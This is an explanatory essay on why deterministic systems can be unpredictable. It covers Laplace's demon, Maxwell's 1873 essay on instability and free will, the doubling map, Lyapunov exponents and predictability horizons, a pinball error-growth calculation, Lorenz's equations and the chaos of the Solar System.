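# Predicting unstable systems from imperfect knowledge of their state: what statistics and averaging can recover

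## Why can a system that follows exact laws be impossible to predict?

Some systems obey laws that leave nothing to chance, yet nobody can predict what they will do beyond a certain time. The weather is a familiar example. A simpler one is a billiard table with a round post in the middle. Newton's laws determine the ball's whole path, but a player who slightly misjudges its initial direction will have no idea where it is after several bounces off the post. Prediction fails because small errors in the forecaster's knowledge of the present can grow. Researchers who study predictability ask how fast these errors grow and what a forecaster can still say when the exact path can no longer be predicted.

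The *state* of a system is the full set of values that, together with the laws, determines what the system does next. For the billiard ball, these are its position and velocity, since a ball at a given spot could be moving in any direction. A *law of motion* is the rule that leads from the state now to the state a moment later. If every state has only one possible future under that rule, the system is *deterministic*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) calls this property "unique evolution". Forecasters never have the true state, only an estimate from instruments that read to a few decimal places and are spaced apart. The *initial error* is the difference between the true state at the start of a forecast and the state the forecaster assumes.

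### Laplace's intelligence

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation, 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the situation of every object at one instant, and can carry out any calculation on these data. To this intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know both the past and the future. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace took the idea from astronomy. Alexis Clairaut had calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb the path of Halley's comet, and predicted that it would next pass near the sun at about the beginning of April 1759. The comet returned that year. Laplace thought that a single molecule of vapour in the air follows a curve as strictly determined as a planet's orbit, and that only human ignorance makes the two look different.

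Laplace's point, as *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) argues, was that people need probability to deal with their ignorance. He was writing in the opening pages of a book about probability, and he placed the human mind "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he imagined. People often misread the passage as a promise that science would one day predict everything.

*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) lists three powers of the imagined being: it can compute anything arbitrarily fast, it knows the true law of motion, and it observes the true state without error. A forecaster might have any of these powers without the others, so they raise three separate questions, which people tend to conflate.

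The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines the world as deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes how things go thereafter. This definition doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict what will happen. Whether our world is deterministic remains open. Many physicists think quantum mechanics rules it out, though David Bohm's version of the theory is deterministic. Even Newton's mechanics may not be fully deterministic. In 2003 the philosopher John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome of a special shape. Newton's equations allow the ball to stay there forever, but they also allow it to start sliding at any moment and in any direction. Other philosophers doubt that such a dome is a proper Newtonian system.

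Even someone who knew the law and the exact state would still have to calculate the future, using a machine that is itself part of the world. According to the same entry, mathematical work of the last two centuries showed convincingly that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's whole future. This limit matters less to ordinary forecasting than it may seem, because a forecast covers only one small part of the world, and the law may be so simple that a child could apply it.

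How far ahead anyone can predict a system from rough data depends on what its law of motion does to the initial error. Two systems can be equally deterministic and equally easy to compute, yet one can be forecast for centuries and the other only for seconds.

A system can be predictable in some respects without being deterministic. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, a lump of radium is not deterministic, and nobody can predict when a given atom will decay. Yet we can reliably predict that about half of the atoms will decay within 1,600 years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on determinism concludes that, for human beings and other finite forecasters, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

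### The bowl, the ridge and the billiard table

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom because of friction. Two marbles released a centimetre apart finish in the same place, so a forecaster who had the starting point wrong by a centimetre would still predict the final position correctly. The system is *stable*, meaning that the initial error shrinks.

If the marble is balanced on a ridge between two valleys, the direction of a slight breath determines which valley it rolls into. A difference too small to see grows as large as the distance between the valleys. A system, or one of its states, is *unstable* if a very small change now can make a large difference within a finite time. This is close to the definition the physicist James Clerk Maxwell gave in 1873.

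The ridge is unstable only at its crest. Suppose someone releases marbles, at rest, at random points along a ten-metre line that runs across the ridge, and measures each position to within a centimetre. The forecast is in doubt only for marbles released within a centimetre of the crest, which is two centimetres out of ten metres, or one release in 500. With measurements good to a millimetre, it is one in 5,000. Everywhere else the forecaster can name the right valley and never needs to revise the forecast. A *threshold* is an isolated state of this kind, with quite different outcomes on its two sides. Thresholds can be dangerous, but an instrument ten times as precise removes nine tenths of the doubtful cases.

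*Chaos* is different because the instability is present almost everywhere and never ends, even though the system is deterministic and its motion stays within bounds. On the billiard table, the straight cushions do little to separate two balls that set off in nearly the same direction. The curved post separates them a little more at every hit, and nearly every path keeps returning to the post. There is therefore no broad range of starting states from which small errors stay small.

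The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on chaos distinguishes two grades of sensitivity to the starting state. In the weak grade, every starting state has neighbours arbitrarily close to it whose paths eventually separate from its own by some fixed distance. In the strong grade, almost all neighbours separate from it, and the separation grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The average rate of this growth is the Lyapunov exponent. Scientists usually mean the strong grade when they speak of chaos. A marble on a ridge does not meet even the weak grade's condition, because a marble well down the left slope has no close neighbours that end up on the right.

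The words "within bounds" matter because exponential separation alone does not make a system hard to predict. If two different numbers are each multiplied by 1.1 over and over, they move apart exponentially, but an error of one per cent at the start is still one per cent after a hundred steps. A chaotic system is hard to predict because it stretches small differences and then folds the result back into the same limited space, so the error grows while the range of possible values does not. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that a system without this stretching and folding is not chaotic.

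No definition of chaos is generally accepted, and the encyclopedia's entry lists counterexamples to all the common ones. The disputes concern borderline cases, and the following example is chaotic by any of the usual standards.

### Doubling a number

The *doubling map* takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole part if the result is 1 or more. It then repeats these steps with the new number. Doubling stretches the gap between nearby numbers, and dropping the whole part puts the result back between 0 and 1.

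Suppose that the true starting number is 0.137 and a forecaster believes it to be 0.138.

| Step | True number | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.096 | 0.104 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.768 | 0.832 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.072 | 0.328 | 0.256 |
| 9 | 0.144 | 0.656 | 0.512 |

The error doubles at each step. After six steps the forecast still looks reasonable, but after nine it is useless, because the error is more than half the number's possible range.

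Binary notation shows why. In binary, the places after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and each holds a 0 or a 1, so 0.1011 is a half plus an eighth plus a sixteenth, or 0.6875. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, just as multiplying by ten does in decimals, so 0.1011 becomes 1.011. Dropping the whole part leaves 0.011, which is 0.375. The law of motion therefore deletes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left.

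A forecaster who knows the first 30 binary digits of the starting number, a precision of about one part in a billion, therefore loses one digit at every step. After 20 steps, ten digits are left, enough to place the number to within about a thousandth. After 29 steps, one digit is left, and the forecaster knows only which half of the range the number lies in. After 30 steps, no known digits are left.

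Even a much more precise measurement extends the forecast only a little. An instrument a thousand times as precise supplies about ten more binary digits, since ten doublings make 1,024, and so it adds about ten steps. An instrument a million times as precise adds about 20. A thousandfold improvement would have removed all but a thousandth of the doubtful cases on the ridge, but here it only delays the point at which every case becomes doubtful. In general, an initial error *e* grows to about 2ⁿ × *e* after *n* steps, until it fills the range, so the forecast stops being useful after about log₂(1/*e*) steps.

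None of this involves chance. The doubling map always takes the same number to the same next number, whereas a truly random process can lead from the same state to different futures. The apparent disorder comes from the far digits of the starting number, which move closer to the front with each step. The results can still look random. *The Bootstrap for Dynamical Systems* (2021) recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann even proposed the map as a generator of random numbers.

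It is less clear whether an observer could tell chaos from chance by watching. A record of which quarter of the billiard table the ball is in, taken every 30 seconds, will look highly random, but the regular motion is plain if the ball's position is recorded ten times a second on a grid of two-centimetre squares. Patrick Suppes argued from theorems about such systems that for some processes no number of observations could decide between a deterministic and a random description, though John Winnie disputed this conclusion. The distinction still matters to forecasters. If the disorder is chaotic, a better measurement of the present lets them predict at least slightly further ahead, whereas true chance sets a limit that no measurement can extend.

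A computer can apply the doubling map exactly and still fail to follow a number for long, because it stores only a limited count of the number's digits and treats the rest as zero. Doubling the stored number involves no rounding, but its digits eventually run out, and from then on it stays at 0. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the Statistical Reliability of Chaotic Simulations at Reduced Precision*, followed every starting value that a set of common and reduced-precision number formats can hold, and found that all of them had reached zero after 149 steps. The count is so high because these formats also hold extremely small numbers, whose first non-zero digit lies far to the right.

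### Three kinds of forecast

A forecaster who can no longer predict a system's exact path can still make a less detailed forecast. It helps to say exactly what that forecast predicts, because people who argue about whether a system is predictable are often talking about different kinds of forecast.

A *forecast of the path* gives the state at a particular time, such as the number at step 25 or the temperature in Paris at noon on Saturday. For the doubling map, this kind of forecast fails after 30 steps.

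A *forecast of probabilities* gives the chance of each possible outcome. Laplace explained the idea with three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white. Someone who does not know which urn is which should give a probability of one third that a ball drawn from the third urn will be black. If they learn that the first urn holds white balls, the probability should rise to one half, and if they learn that the second does too, it should rise to one. The probability changes while the contents of the urns stay the same, because it depends partly on the world and partly on what the person knows about it.

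Frigg and colleagues apply this to chaos with a character called the Senior Apprentice, who has the demon's computing power and the true law, but only imprecise observations. She assigns probabilities to all the starting states that fit her observations, then uses the law to calculate how those probabilities change over time. Her forecasts of the path fail, but her probabilities remain as informative as her data permit at every later time, though this depends heavily on her having the true law. Weather services do something similar when they run a model from many slightly different starting states. If it rains in Washington in 30 per cent of the runs, they have a basis for forecasting a 30 per cent chance of rain. In the doubling map with 30 known digits, the probability that the number is in the lower half is either 0 or 1 up to step 29, and one half from step 30 onwards. A forecast of one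 half is correct, but it doesn't help anyone who must bet on that step.

A *forecast of an average* describes many steps, or many cases, taken together. Suppose that the digits of the starting number are as random as tosses of a fair coin, which is true of a number picked evenly at random between 0 and 1. Over 10,000 steps, the number will then be in the lower half about 5,000 times, give or take 50 or so. The forecaster can predict this without knowing any of the starting digits. Some starting numbers are exceptions. For example, exactly one seventh leads to two sevenths, then four sevenths, then back to one seventh, so the number spends two thirds of its time in the lower half. Such starting numbers are so rare that a random pick has no chance of hitting one, but the computer in the experiment always starts from one, and a long average of its output tends to 0 instead of the correct value,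 one half.

One kind of forecast also can't replace another. If someone releases a thousand marbles as near the crest of the ridge as a steady hand can manage, about half will roll each way. If the valleys are equally far from the crest, the average resting place will be close to the crest. The crest is then an excellent forecast of the average, even though no marble comes to rest near it.

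## What did Maxwell argue in 1873, and what did later work change?

In *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, Maxwell asked whether the progress of physics favours determinism over free will. He read the essay on 11 February 1873 to a small discussion club of old friends in Cambridge, several of them theologians. His biographers first published it in 1882, in his *Life*. Maxwell thought that people pick up much of their philosophy from the science they learn, and that they had so far learned from physics mainly about systems in which small errors stay small. He wanted to know what they would conclude if they also studied systems in which small errors grow.

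### Dynamical and statistical knowledge

Maxwell expected the new theory of molecules to change people's thinking by making them notice two kinds of knowledge, which he called dynamical and statistical. He illustrated them with two ways of studying people. In the dynamical method, an observer follows individual men, learns their history, analyses their motives, and compares what he expects them to do with what they do. In the statistical method, he sorts people into groups, counts the members of each, and looks for regularities in the counts. The counts describe an imaginary "Mean Man" rather than any particular person.

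Maxwell considered the dynamical method the only perfect one in principle. Using statistics means admitting that one cannot follow each case, and he argued that physicists had to admit this about all matter. The smallest visible speck contains a vast number of molecules, each moving as fast as a cannon ball. An experimenter can measure how the speck's centre of gravity moves, but cannot follow any single molecule, and molecules keep passing from one group to another. So if the molecular theory is true, all our knowledge of matter is statistical, and the regularities found in physics laboratories are of the same kind as those that the historian Henry Buckle marvelled at in social statistics. Physicists can now trap and watch a single atom, so this is no longer true of all matter, but it remains true of matter in everyday quantities.

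Maxwell also noticed that statistical knowledge is better for predicting the future than for reconstructing the past. An astronomer can calculate where a planet was as easily as where it will be, by changing the sign of time in the equations. But when heat spreads through a body, we can always calculate its future state and almost never its past state.

A metal bar with alternate warm and cool bands shows why. Suppose the temperature difference between the bands starts at 8 degrees and halves every minute. After ten minutes it is less than a hundredth of a degree, and an ordinary thermometer can't distinguish the bar from one that never had bands. The future of either bar is easy to predict because any error about the bands shrinks, but its past is hard to work out because an error of a hundredth of a degree now becomes an error of ten degrees about the state ten minutes ago. The same process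 is therefore stable when calculated forwards and unstable when calculated backwards. Maxwell went on from heat to discuss stability, which he thought would help with questions like this one.

### When approximate knowledge is not enough

Maxwell called the condition of a system stable if an infinitely small change in its present state alters its future state by only an infinitely small amount. He called it unstable if such a change may produce a finite difference in a finite time. The essay became famous among students of chaos for his conclusion that, where conditions are unstable, nobody can predict future events from only approximate knowledge of the present.

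Maxwell's claim is too strong as he worded it. The marble on the ridge is a counterexample, since a forecaster can correctly predict which valley it will roll into for nearly every release. Prediction fails only if the system is at or near the unstable condition, and Maxwell relied on this later in the essay.

Taken literally, the words "infinitely small" in Maxwell's definition make a system stable even if its errors double every second, although such growth is typical of chaos. A forecaster can make the error after ten seconds, or any other fixed time, as small as he likes by starting with a smaller one, so an infinitely small change makes only an infinitely small difference by then. Modern definitions of sensitivity avoid this result because they set no time limit within which the paths must separate. Maxwell's strict wording suits a knife edge, where two paths separate at once, but most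 of his examples need only the looser "very small".

Maxwell next compared two maxims that people tend to confuse. One is that the same antecedents always lead to the same consequents. He granted that nobody can deny this, but thought it of little use because the same antecedents never occur together again. He added that, for all we know, an event's exact date and place might be among its antecedents, in which case experience would teach us nothing.

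The other maxim, that like antecedents lead to like consequents, is useful because all experiment relies on it. An engineer who tests a beam can only come close to the exact state of yesterday's beam, and trusts that the result will be close as well. Maxwell thought the maxim held for the larger motions of the Solar System, but it fails wherever there is instability, as in the doubling map, which still obeys the first maxim.

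### Crystals, rocks and gun-cotton

Maxwell took his first example of the second maxim's failure from optics, which he ranked next to astronomy as an orderly science. When light enters glass, a small change in its direction outside produces a small change in its direction inside. Some crystals split a ray in two, but each of the two rays still behaves this way. Biaxial crystals, such as topaz, have two exceptional directions called ray-axes. If a ray inside the crystal runs almost along one of them, a small change in its direction greatly changes the direction in which the light comes out. Maxwell called such an exception a singularity or a singular point. He expected far more of them in more complicated phenomena, and wrote that the number of unstable cases increases extremely fast with the number of variables.

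Maxwell also gave examples from outside optics. Frost loosens a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark sets fire to a forest, a word starts a war, and a spore blights the potato crop. In all such cases, he said, the system has potential energy that it can't begin to release until it reaches a certain configuration. The work needed to bring it there may be infinitesimally small and bears no definite proportion to the energy released.

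A one-tonne rock that falls 500 metres releases about five million joules. If a push of ten newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, dislodges the rock by moving it one millimetre, the push supplies only a hundredth of a joule. If the frost has loosened the rock further, a tenth of that push is enough, and the fall releases just as much energy. So a forecaster can't ignore an influence merely because it is small.

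Some of Maxwell's own cases don't involve the release of stored energy. The ray in the crystal changes direction sharply because of the way the crystal transmits light, and the billiard ball and its round post release no stored energy either. Stored energy explains why small causes can have violent effects, but a system can be unpredictable without it.

Maxwell drew a practical remedy from the example of gun-cotton, an explosive made by treating cotton with nitric acid. Chemists were far from knowing the exact conditions under which it explodes. They looked for a kind that had never yet exploded in the relevant circumstances, and did not try very hard to predict when a given batch would go off by itself. They tested this kind many times, over long periods, with slight irregularities in its manufacture and storage. If it tolerated all of these irregularities, they did not need to measure them.

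Maxwell also described two more ways to make predictions, both for human conduct. He argued that statistics can predict the behaviour of people "who have no character at all", especially in crowds. People of settled character can be predicted individually, but only for the kinds of action in which their character is settled. For example, a man who has paid his debts promptly for thirty years will probably pay the next one, but his record is little help in predicting what he would do in a shipwreck.

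### What he concluded about free will

Maxwell allowed free will no more than an infinitesimal range. He wrote that we sometimes find ourselves on a physical or moral watershed, where an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys we go down. Believers in free will hold that in some of these cases the self alone decides, while determinists hold that earlier conditions of body and mind decide in every case and that the self is mistaken in thinking itself the cause. Maxwell described both doctrines without endorsing either. He also refused to discuss what God might foresee, since his subject was a science that depends on measurement.

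Maxwell concluded that if physicists studied instabilities, this might remove a prejudice in favour of determinism, which he said comes from assuming that future physics will be an enlarged copy of past physics. He did not say that determinism is false or that physics had proved that the will is free.

In *Continuity, Causality and Determinism in Mathematical Physics*, van Strien (2014) reads the essay and Maxwell's letters as suggesting that an immaterial cause could tip an unstable body one way or the other by a violation of physical law too small for anyone to detect. Van Strien explains this idea by a dispute over the conservation of energy. The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz had argued in 1861 that the law leaves no room for a special vital force in living bodies, and in 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond used it against the idea that the mind can act on matter.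 Maxwell accepted that the soul does not power the body, but he thought it might steer it. In a letter of 1862 he compared the soul to a man who pulls a trigger while the gunpowder drives the bullet.

But pulling a trigger takes some energy, however little. The French physicist Joseph Boussinesq tried to reduce the amount to exactly zero. He pointed to equations of motion that have more than one solution for the same starting state, including those for a dome like Norton's. He argued that a directing principle could then determine which solution the system followed without using any force. In an 1879 letter quoted by Van Strien, Maxwell called this a powerful method against metaphysical arguments about cause and effect, but expected it to prove "very expensive". It works only if certain quantities have mathematically exact values.

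Maxwell's letters show that he took the idea of a steering soul seriously, but he claims less in the essay. The essay's modest conclusion still holds, because an observer of limited accuracy can't confirm determinism by successful prediction in cases where prediction fails. That failure doesn't confirm free will either, since the balanced rock is as unstable as anything in a brain and nobody thinks it has free will.

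### Are the unstable points isolated?

Maxwell's confidence that individuals are often predictable rests on his claim that singular points are "by their very nature isolated" and make up no appreciable fraction of the course of our existence. He gave no proof, though the claim looks obvious for the crest of a ridge, or for two axes among all the directions in a crystal.

But even isolated points of instability can spoil a long forecast. Suppose a marble rolls down a hillside with many ridges, and at each ridge there is a 1 in 500 chance that the forecaster cannot tell which side it will take. If the cases are independent and the measuring error is always the same, the chance of passing 500 ridges without a doubtful case is about 37 per cent. For 1,500 ridges it is about 5 per cent. The outcome is in doubt for very little of the descent, but the risk to the forecast grows with the number of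 ridges. Maxwell himself remarked that unstable cases multiply rapidly with the number of variables, which should have made him less confident here.

Later mathematicians also found systems in which the unstable states are not isolated. In *Les surfaces à courbures opposées et leurs lignes géodésiques* (1898), Hadamard studied motion on surfaces that are saddle-shaped at practically every point. A ball that slides over such a surface without friction, and with no force on it except the one that holds it there, follows a *geodesic*, the straightest path the surface allows. On a flat floor, two balls that leave the same point at an angle of a thousandth of a radian, about a twentieth of a degree, are seven millimetres apart after seven metres. On a surface that everywhere has the curvature of a saddle with radii of one metre, they are more than half a metre apart after the same distance. They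 separate this far without passing a crest, because every part of the surface helps to separate them.

Hadamard's surfaces have several sheets that run off to infinity. Some balls escape along one of these sheets, while others circle in the middle forever. Arbitrarily close to any direction that keeps a ball in the middle, there are other directions that also keep it there and some that let it escape. If a ball starts near one of the directions that would keep it in the middle, a forecaster who knows its direction only approximately therefore cannot say whether it will escape. This example refutes the idea that singular points must be isolated, because each direction that keeps a ball in the middle has others like it arbitrarily close. It doesn't show that most starting states are sensitive, because such directions are rare on surfaces whose sheets widen outwards.

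The French geometer Étienne Ghys, in *Géodésiques sur les surfaces à courbure négative*, treats Hadamard's paper as the origin of the subject. In the paper's introduction, Hadamard wrote that problems simple enough for mathematicians to solve outright are exceptional and give a false idea of what happens in general.

Billiard tables support Maxwell's argument. In *Natural Laws and Human Prediction*, the Russian physicist Boris Chirikov reports that a ball moves chaotically on a table of almost any shape, apart from the circle, the ellipse, the rectangle and a few others. A textbook would begin with these exceptions. If the table's edge is smooth enough, the ball's motion can be either regular or chaotic, depending on how it starts. So Maxwell's claim holds for some systems but not others, and in many systems it holds only for some starting states.

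Pierre Duhem, a physicist and philosopher, discussed Hadamard's result in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He asked readers to picture a ball sliding over the forehead of a bull whose horns stretch to infinity. He argued that no matter how precisely a physicist measures the ball's starting position and direction, the physicist can't deduce whether it will circle a horn forever or run off along it. Duhem concluded that such a deduction is forever useless to physics.

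*Blindspots of Empiricism in the Discovery of Chaos Theory* (Park, 2025) traces Duhem's verdict to positivism, whose followers rejected unobservable causes and regarded laws of nature as summaries of observed regularities. That view left no room in physics for a difference too small to measure, even if it had large effects later. Maxwell had started from the same limit on measurement but concluded that physicists ought to study the unstable cases. Duhem was partly right, because a forecast of the ball's final path does fail. But physicists can use the same mathematics to find which outcomes are possible and how long a forecast stays useful.

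Henri Poincaré considered the same question for the weather in *Science and Method* (1908), in passages translated by Ruelle (2014) in *Early chaos theory*. He wrote that when a cause too small to notice has an effect we cannot miss, we say the effect is due to chance. In his example, meteorologists can see that a cyclone will form, but not where. A tenth of a degree more or less at some arbitrary place determines which countries the cyclone devastates, and weather observations were neither close enough together nor precise enough to detect that difference.

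The cyclone is a harder case than Maxwell's rock, because a careful person can find the balanced rock, inspect it and prop it up, whereas Poincaré's tenth of a degree could be anywhere, so the forecaster would have to measure everything more precisely. Poincaré offered the cyclone as an illustration, without proving that the atmosphere behaves this way or calculating how fast the error grows. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three simple equations, loosely based on convection in a fluid, whose solutions stay within bounds while neighbouring ones keep separating. In the 1980s Jack Wisdom and Jacques Laskar computed the motion of the Solar System, Maxwell's example of stability, and found it unstable over long periods. Chirikov adds that Halley's comet, whose return had impressed Laplace, moves chaotically under the pull of Jupiter.

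### Maxwell as a forerunner

In *Maxwell on Chaos* (1993), Brian Hunt and James Yorke drew physicists' attention to Maxwell's 1873 essay. When Motter and Campbell wrote that Lorenz revealed deterministic predictability to be an illusion, Ruelle objected that Poincaré knew this half a century before Lorenz. In their reply, *Early chaos theory* (2014), Motter and Campbell cite Hunt and Yorke's article and credit Maxwell with seeing, decades before Poincaré, that sensitivity to the starting state means a loss of predictability. On this narrow point, the 1873 text gives Maxwell priority over both Poincaré and Lorenz.

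Maxwell was further from the idea of chaos itself. Chirikov traces the basic idea back to Poincaré and Hadamard "and even to Maxwell", but Maxwell did not discuss the condition that a chaotic motion must also stay within bounds. In his examples, a falling rock and exploding gun-cotton release their stored energy once and do not return to their unstable states, so he could not have seen in them an error that keeps growing.

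Maxwell had a better example of instability in his own theory of gases. When two round molecules collide, a small error about their paths grows, as it does when a billiard ball hits a round post, and in a closed vessel the molecules never stop colliding. Yet in the essay he said only that we cannot trace the molecules, and he did not connect this with the instability he defined a few paragraphs later.

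## How fast does a small error grow, and how far ahead can one see?

Maxwell explained why prediction fails near an unstable state but gave no way to calculate when. That calculation requires knowing how fast errors grow. In the doubling map, every step doubles the error. In most chaotic systems, errors grow faster at some moments than at others, so the average rate matters most over a long forecast. This average is called the Lyapunov exponent, after Aleksandr Lyapunov, a Russian mathematician who studied the stability of motion in the 1890s.

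### From the growth rate to the horizon

Suppose that a very small initial error δ₀ grows exponentially at an average rate λ. After a time *t* it has become roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ × e^(λt)

where *e* is about 2.718 and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. For the doubling map e^λ must equal 2, so λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 per step. If λ is negative, errors shrink, as they do for the marble in the bowl.

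Now suppose that the user of the forecast can tolerate an error of up to Δ. The forecast stays useful until δ(t) reaches Δ. Putting Δ in place of δ(t), dividing by δ₀, taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

The time T is the *predictability horizon*. A small error grows by a factor of *e* in a time 1/λ, called the *Lyapunov time*. For the doubling map with an initial error of one part in a billion and a tolerated error of one half, the formula gives 29 steps, which agrees with the count of digits.

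In this formula, the length of the forecast depends on the initial error only through a logarithm, so each equal extension requires reducing that error by the same factor. Cutting the initial error to a tenth adds 2.3 Lyapunov times, and adding another 2.3 requires another tenfold cut. If the initial error is a thousandth of what the user can tolerate, a forecaster must reduce it to a millionth of that tolerance to see twice as far ahead, and to a trillionth to see four times as far. Tolerating a forecast error ten times larger also adds only 2.3 Lyapunov times.

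The prediction horizon can be much longer than the Lyapunov time, though the two are easily confused. *Formation of stable exoplanetary systems around pulsars by capture* (2026), for example, describes the Lyapunov time as an estimate of the time beyond which detailed prediction of orbits is effectively impossible. That is true only if the initial error is already more than a third of the tolerated error. The doubling map has a Lyapunov time of 1.4 steps, but a forecaster who knows the initial state to 30 binary digits can predict 29 steps ahead.

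The exact definition of λ takes two limits in a fixed order, as Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*. First the initial error shrinks towards zero, then the time over which one averages its growth goes to infinity. The order matters because the motion is bounded, so any error of fixed size eventually stops growing, and its average growth rate over infinite time would be zero. The horizon formula therefore holds strictly only while the initial error and the tolerated error are both very small.

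### Twelve bounces of a pinball

School geometry is enough to work out how fast an error grows in a simple enough system. Heninger (2023) does this for a pinball table in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The table has three round disks of radius R = 2 cm at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with a gap of L = 5 cm between each pair. The board is level and frictionless, and the ball loses no energy when it bounces, so its speed stays constant.

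Take two possible paths of the ball that approach a disk in parallel, a tiny distance *db* apart.

1. If a path is aimed a distance *b* to one side of the disk's centre, the ball hits the disk where b = R sin θ. Here θ is the angle between the ball's path and the line from the disk's centre to the point of impact. The two paths therefore strike at angles that differ by dθ = db / (R cos θ).
2. The ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so a difference of dθ at the point of impact turns into a difference of 2dθ between the outgoing directions.
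3. The ball must travel at least L to reach the next disk. By then the two paths are at least 2L × dθ apart, which equals (2L/R) × db / cos θ. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the separation is at least (2L/R) × db.

With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold at every bounce, and λ is at least 1.6 per bounce. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million, in twelve bounces, reaching at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it.

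Each bounce multiplies the error by about five, so a start a thousand times as precise would add only about four bounces (5⁴ is 625 and 5⁵ is 3,125). If a mechanic could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error would reach the same 2.4 cm after three or four bounces. Improving that precision a millionfold, to the width of an atom, would add fewer than nine bounces.

Heninger assumes that the player knows the ball's speed and direction exactly, but any error in these would shorten the forecast. He also leaves out the slope of real tables and the kick that many of their bumpers give the ball. He treats the ball as a point, which makes the forecast look harder than it is. A real pinball is about 2.7 cm across, so its centre turns back well before it reaches a disk's edge, as though the disks were larger and the gaps smaller. With the ball's size included, the error for a ball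 bouncing straight back and forth between two disks grows about threefold per bounce, and takes about 17 bounces to grow from an atom's width to 2.4 cm.

Heninger's claim that nobody could ever start the ball more precisely than an atom's width is also doubtful. He bases it on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that the more exactly an object's position is fixed, the less exactly its velocity can be. But this trade-off matters less for heavier objects. For a steel ball of 80 grams moving at a metre per second, the error could in principle be as small as around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. Vibration and heat would spoil the experiment long before it reached that precision. Even so, if the error grows fivefold with each bounce, the extra precision would add only ten bounces to the prediction, so his broader point holds even if his starting error is far too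 large.

### Lorenz's three equations

Lorenz came across this kind of growth by accident in about 1961, while running a simplified weather model on a small computer. To re-examine part of an earlier run, he restarted the model from numbers on its printout. The new run followed the old one for a while and then diverged completely. According to *The coyote who found chaos* (2026), he checked the paper tape and restarted the program, and the same thing happened. The printout gave fewer decimal places than the computer's memory held, and the model had amplified the rounding error.

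Two years later Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, published his three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below, which amplify small errors in the same way:

dX/dt = −10X + 10Y

dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X measures how strongly the fluid circulates, and its sign gives the direction. Y measures the temperature difference between the rising and the sinking fluid, and Z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady change with height. The products XZ and XY keep the motion within bounds. The number 28 is the strength of the heating. When the heating strength is above 24.74, steady circulation is unstable, and the fluid swings back and forth and reverses its circulation at irregular intervals.

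Lorenz found some order in this by plotting each peak value of Z against the next. The points fell on a single narrow curve, so someone who didn't know the equations could have used it to forecast the next peak from the last one. To see what the curve implies for errors, Lorenz replaced it with a rule for numbers between 0 and 1. The rule doubles a number less than one half. If the number is larger, the rule doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. Either way, a small error doubles, as in the doubling map.

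One circuit, from peak to peak, takes about 0.7 model time units. An error that doubles in that time has an exponent of about 0.69/0.7, or roughly 1. Direct calculation from the three equations gives an exponent of about 0.9, so a small error grows tenfold in about 2.5 time units. Lorenz acknowledged that he had not proved his conclusions, which rested on one finite computer run. The mathematician Warwick Tucker proved them in 2002.

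*How chaotic is chaos?*, a post on the scientific computing blog Stochastic Lifestyle, measures how much precision a longer prediction needs in this system. The author changed one of the constants from 10 to 10.000000000000001, and the new path separated from the old one at about time 45. The formula predicts a little over 40. He then ran a hundred copies of the calculation, each with small random errors at every step. With ordinary 64-bit numbers, the copies stayed together until about time 35. To reach time 60, he needed an accuracy of about 10⁻³² per step, which is at the limit of 128-bit numbers. The formula suggests this accuracy would reach time 80 or so, and the author calls his method heuristic, so his figure is probably pessimistic. But even by the formula's estimate, doubling the number of digits only doubles how far ahead one can predict.

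Lorenz concluded that precise weather forecasts for the very distant future are impossible, but he could not say how distant. He wrote that, as far as his results went, it might be a few days or a few centuries.

### The Solar System

Maxwell was right to treat the Solar System as stable over any period that concerned him. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) describes how Laskar detected its chaos in 1989. Computers of the time could not follow the planets for long, because Mercury moves so fast that the calculation has to advance in steps of about half a day. Laskar averaged out the planets' motion around their orbits and followed only the slow changes in the orbits. His equations had 153,824 terms, but he could advance them 500 years at a time. He found a Lyapunov time of about five million years, and Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom confirmed it in 1992 with a direct calculation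 over 100 million years.

An error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every ten million years, by Laskar's figures. An error of 15 metres today becomes 150 metres after ten million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million. The forecast horizon is thus about 20 Lyapunov times. Astronomers would have to know the Earth's position today to within 1.5 centimetres to forecast it for 130 million years instead of 100 million.

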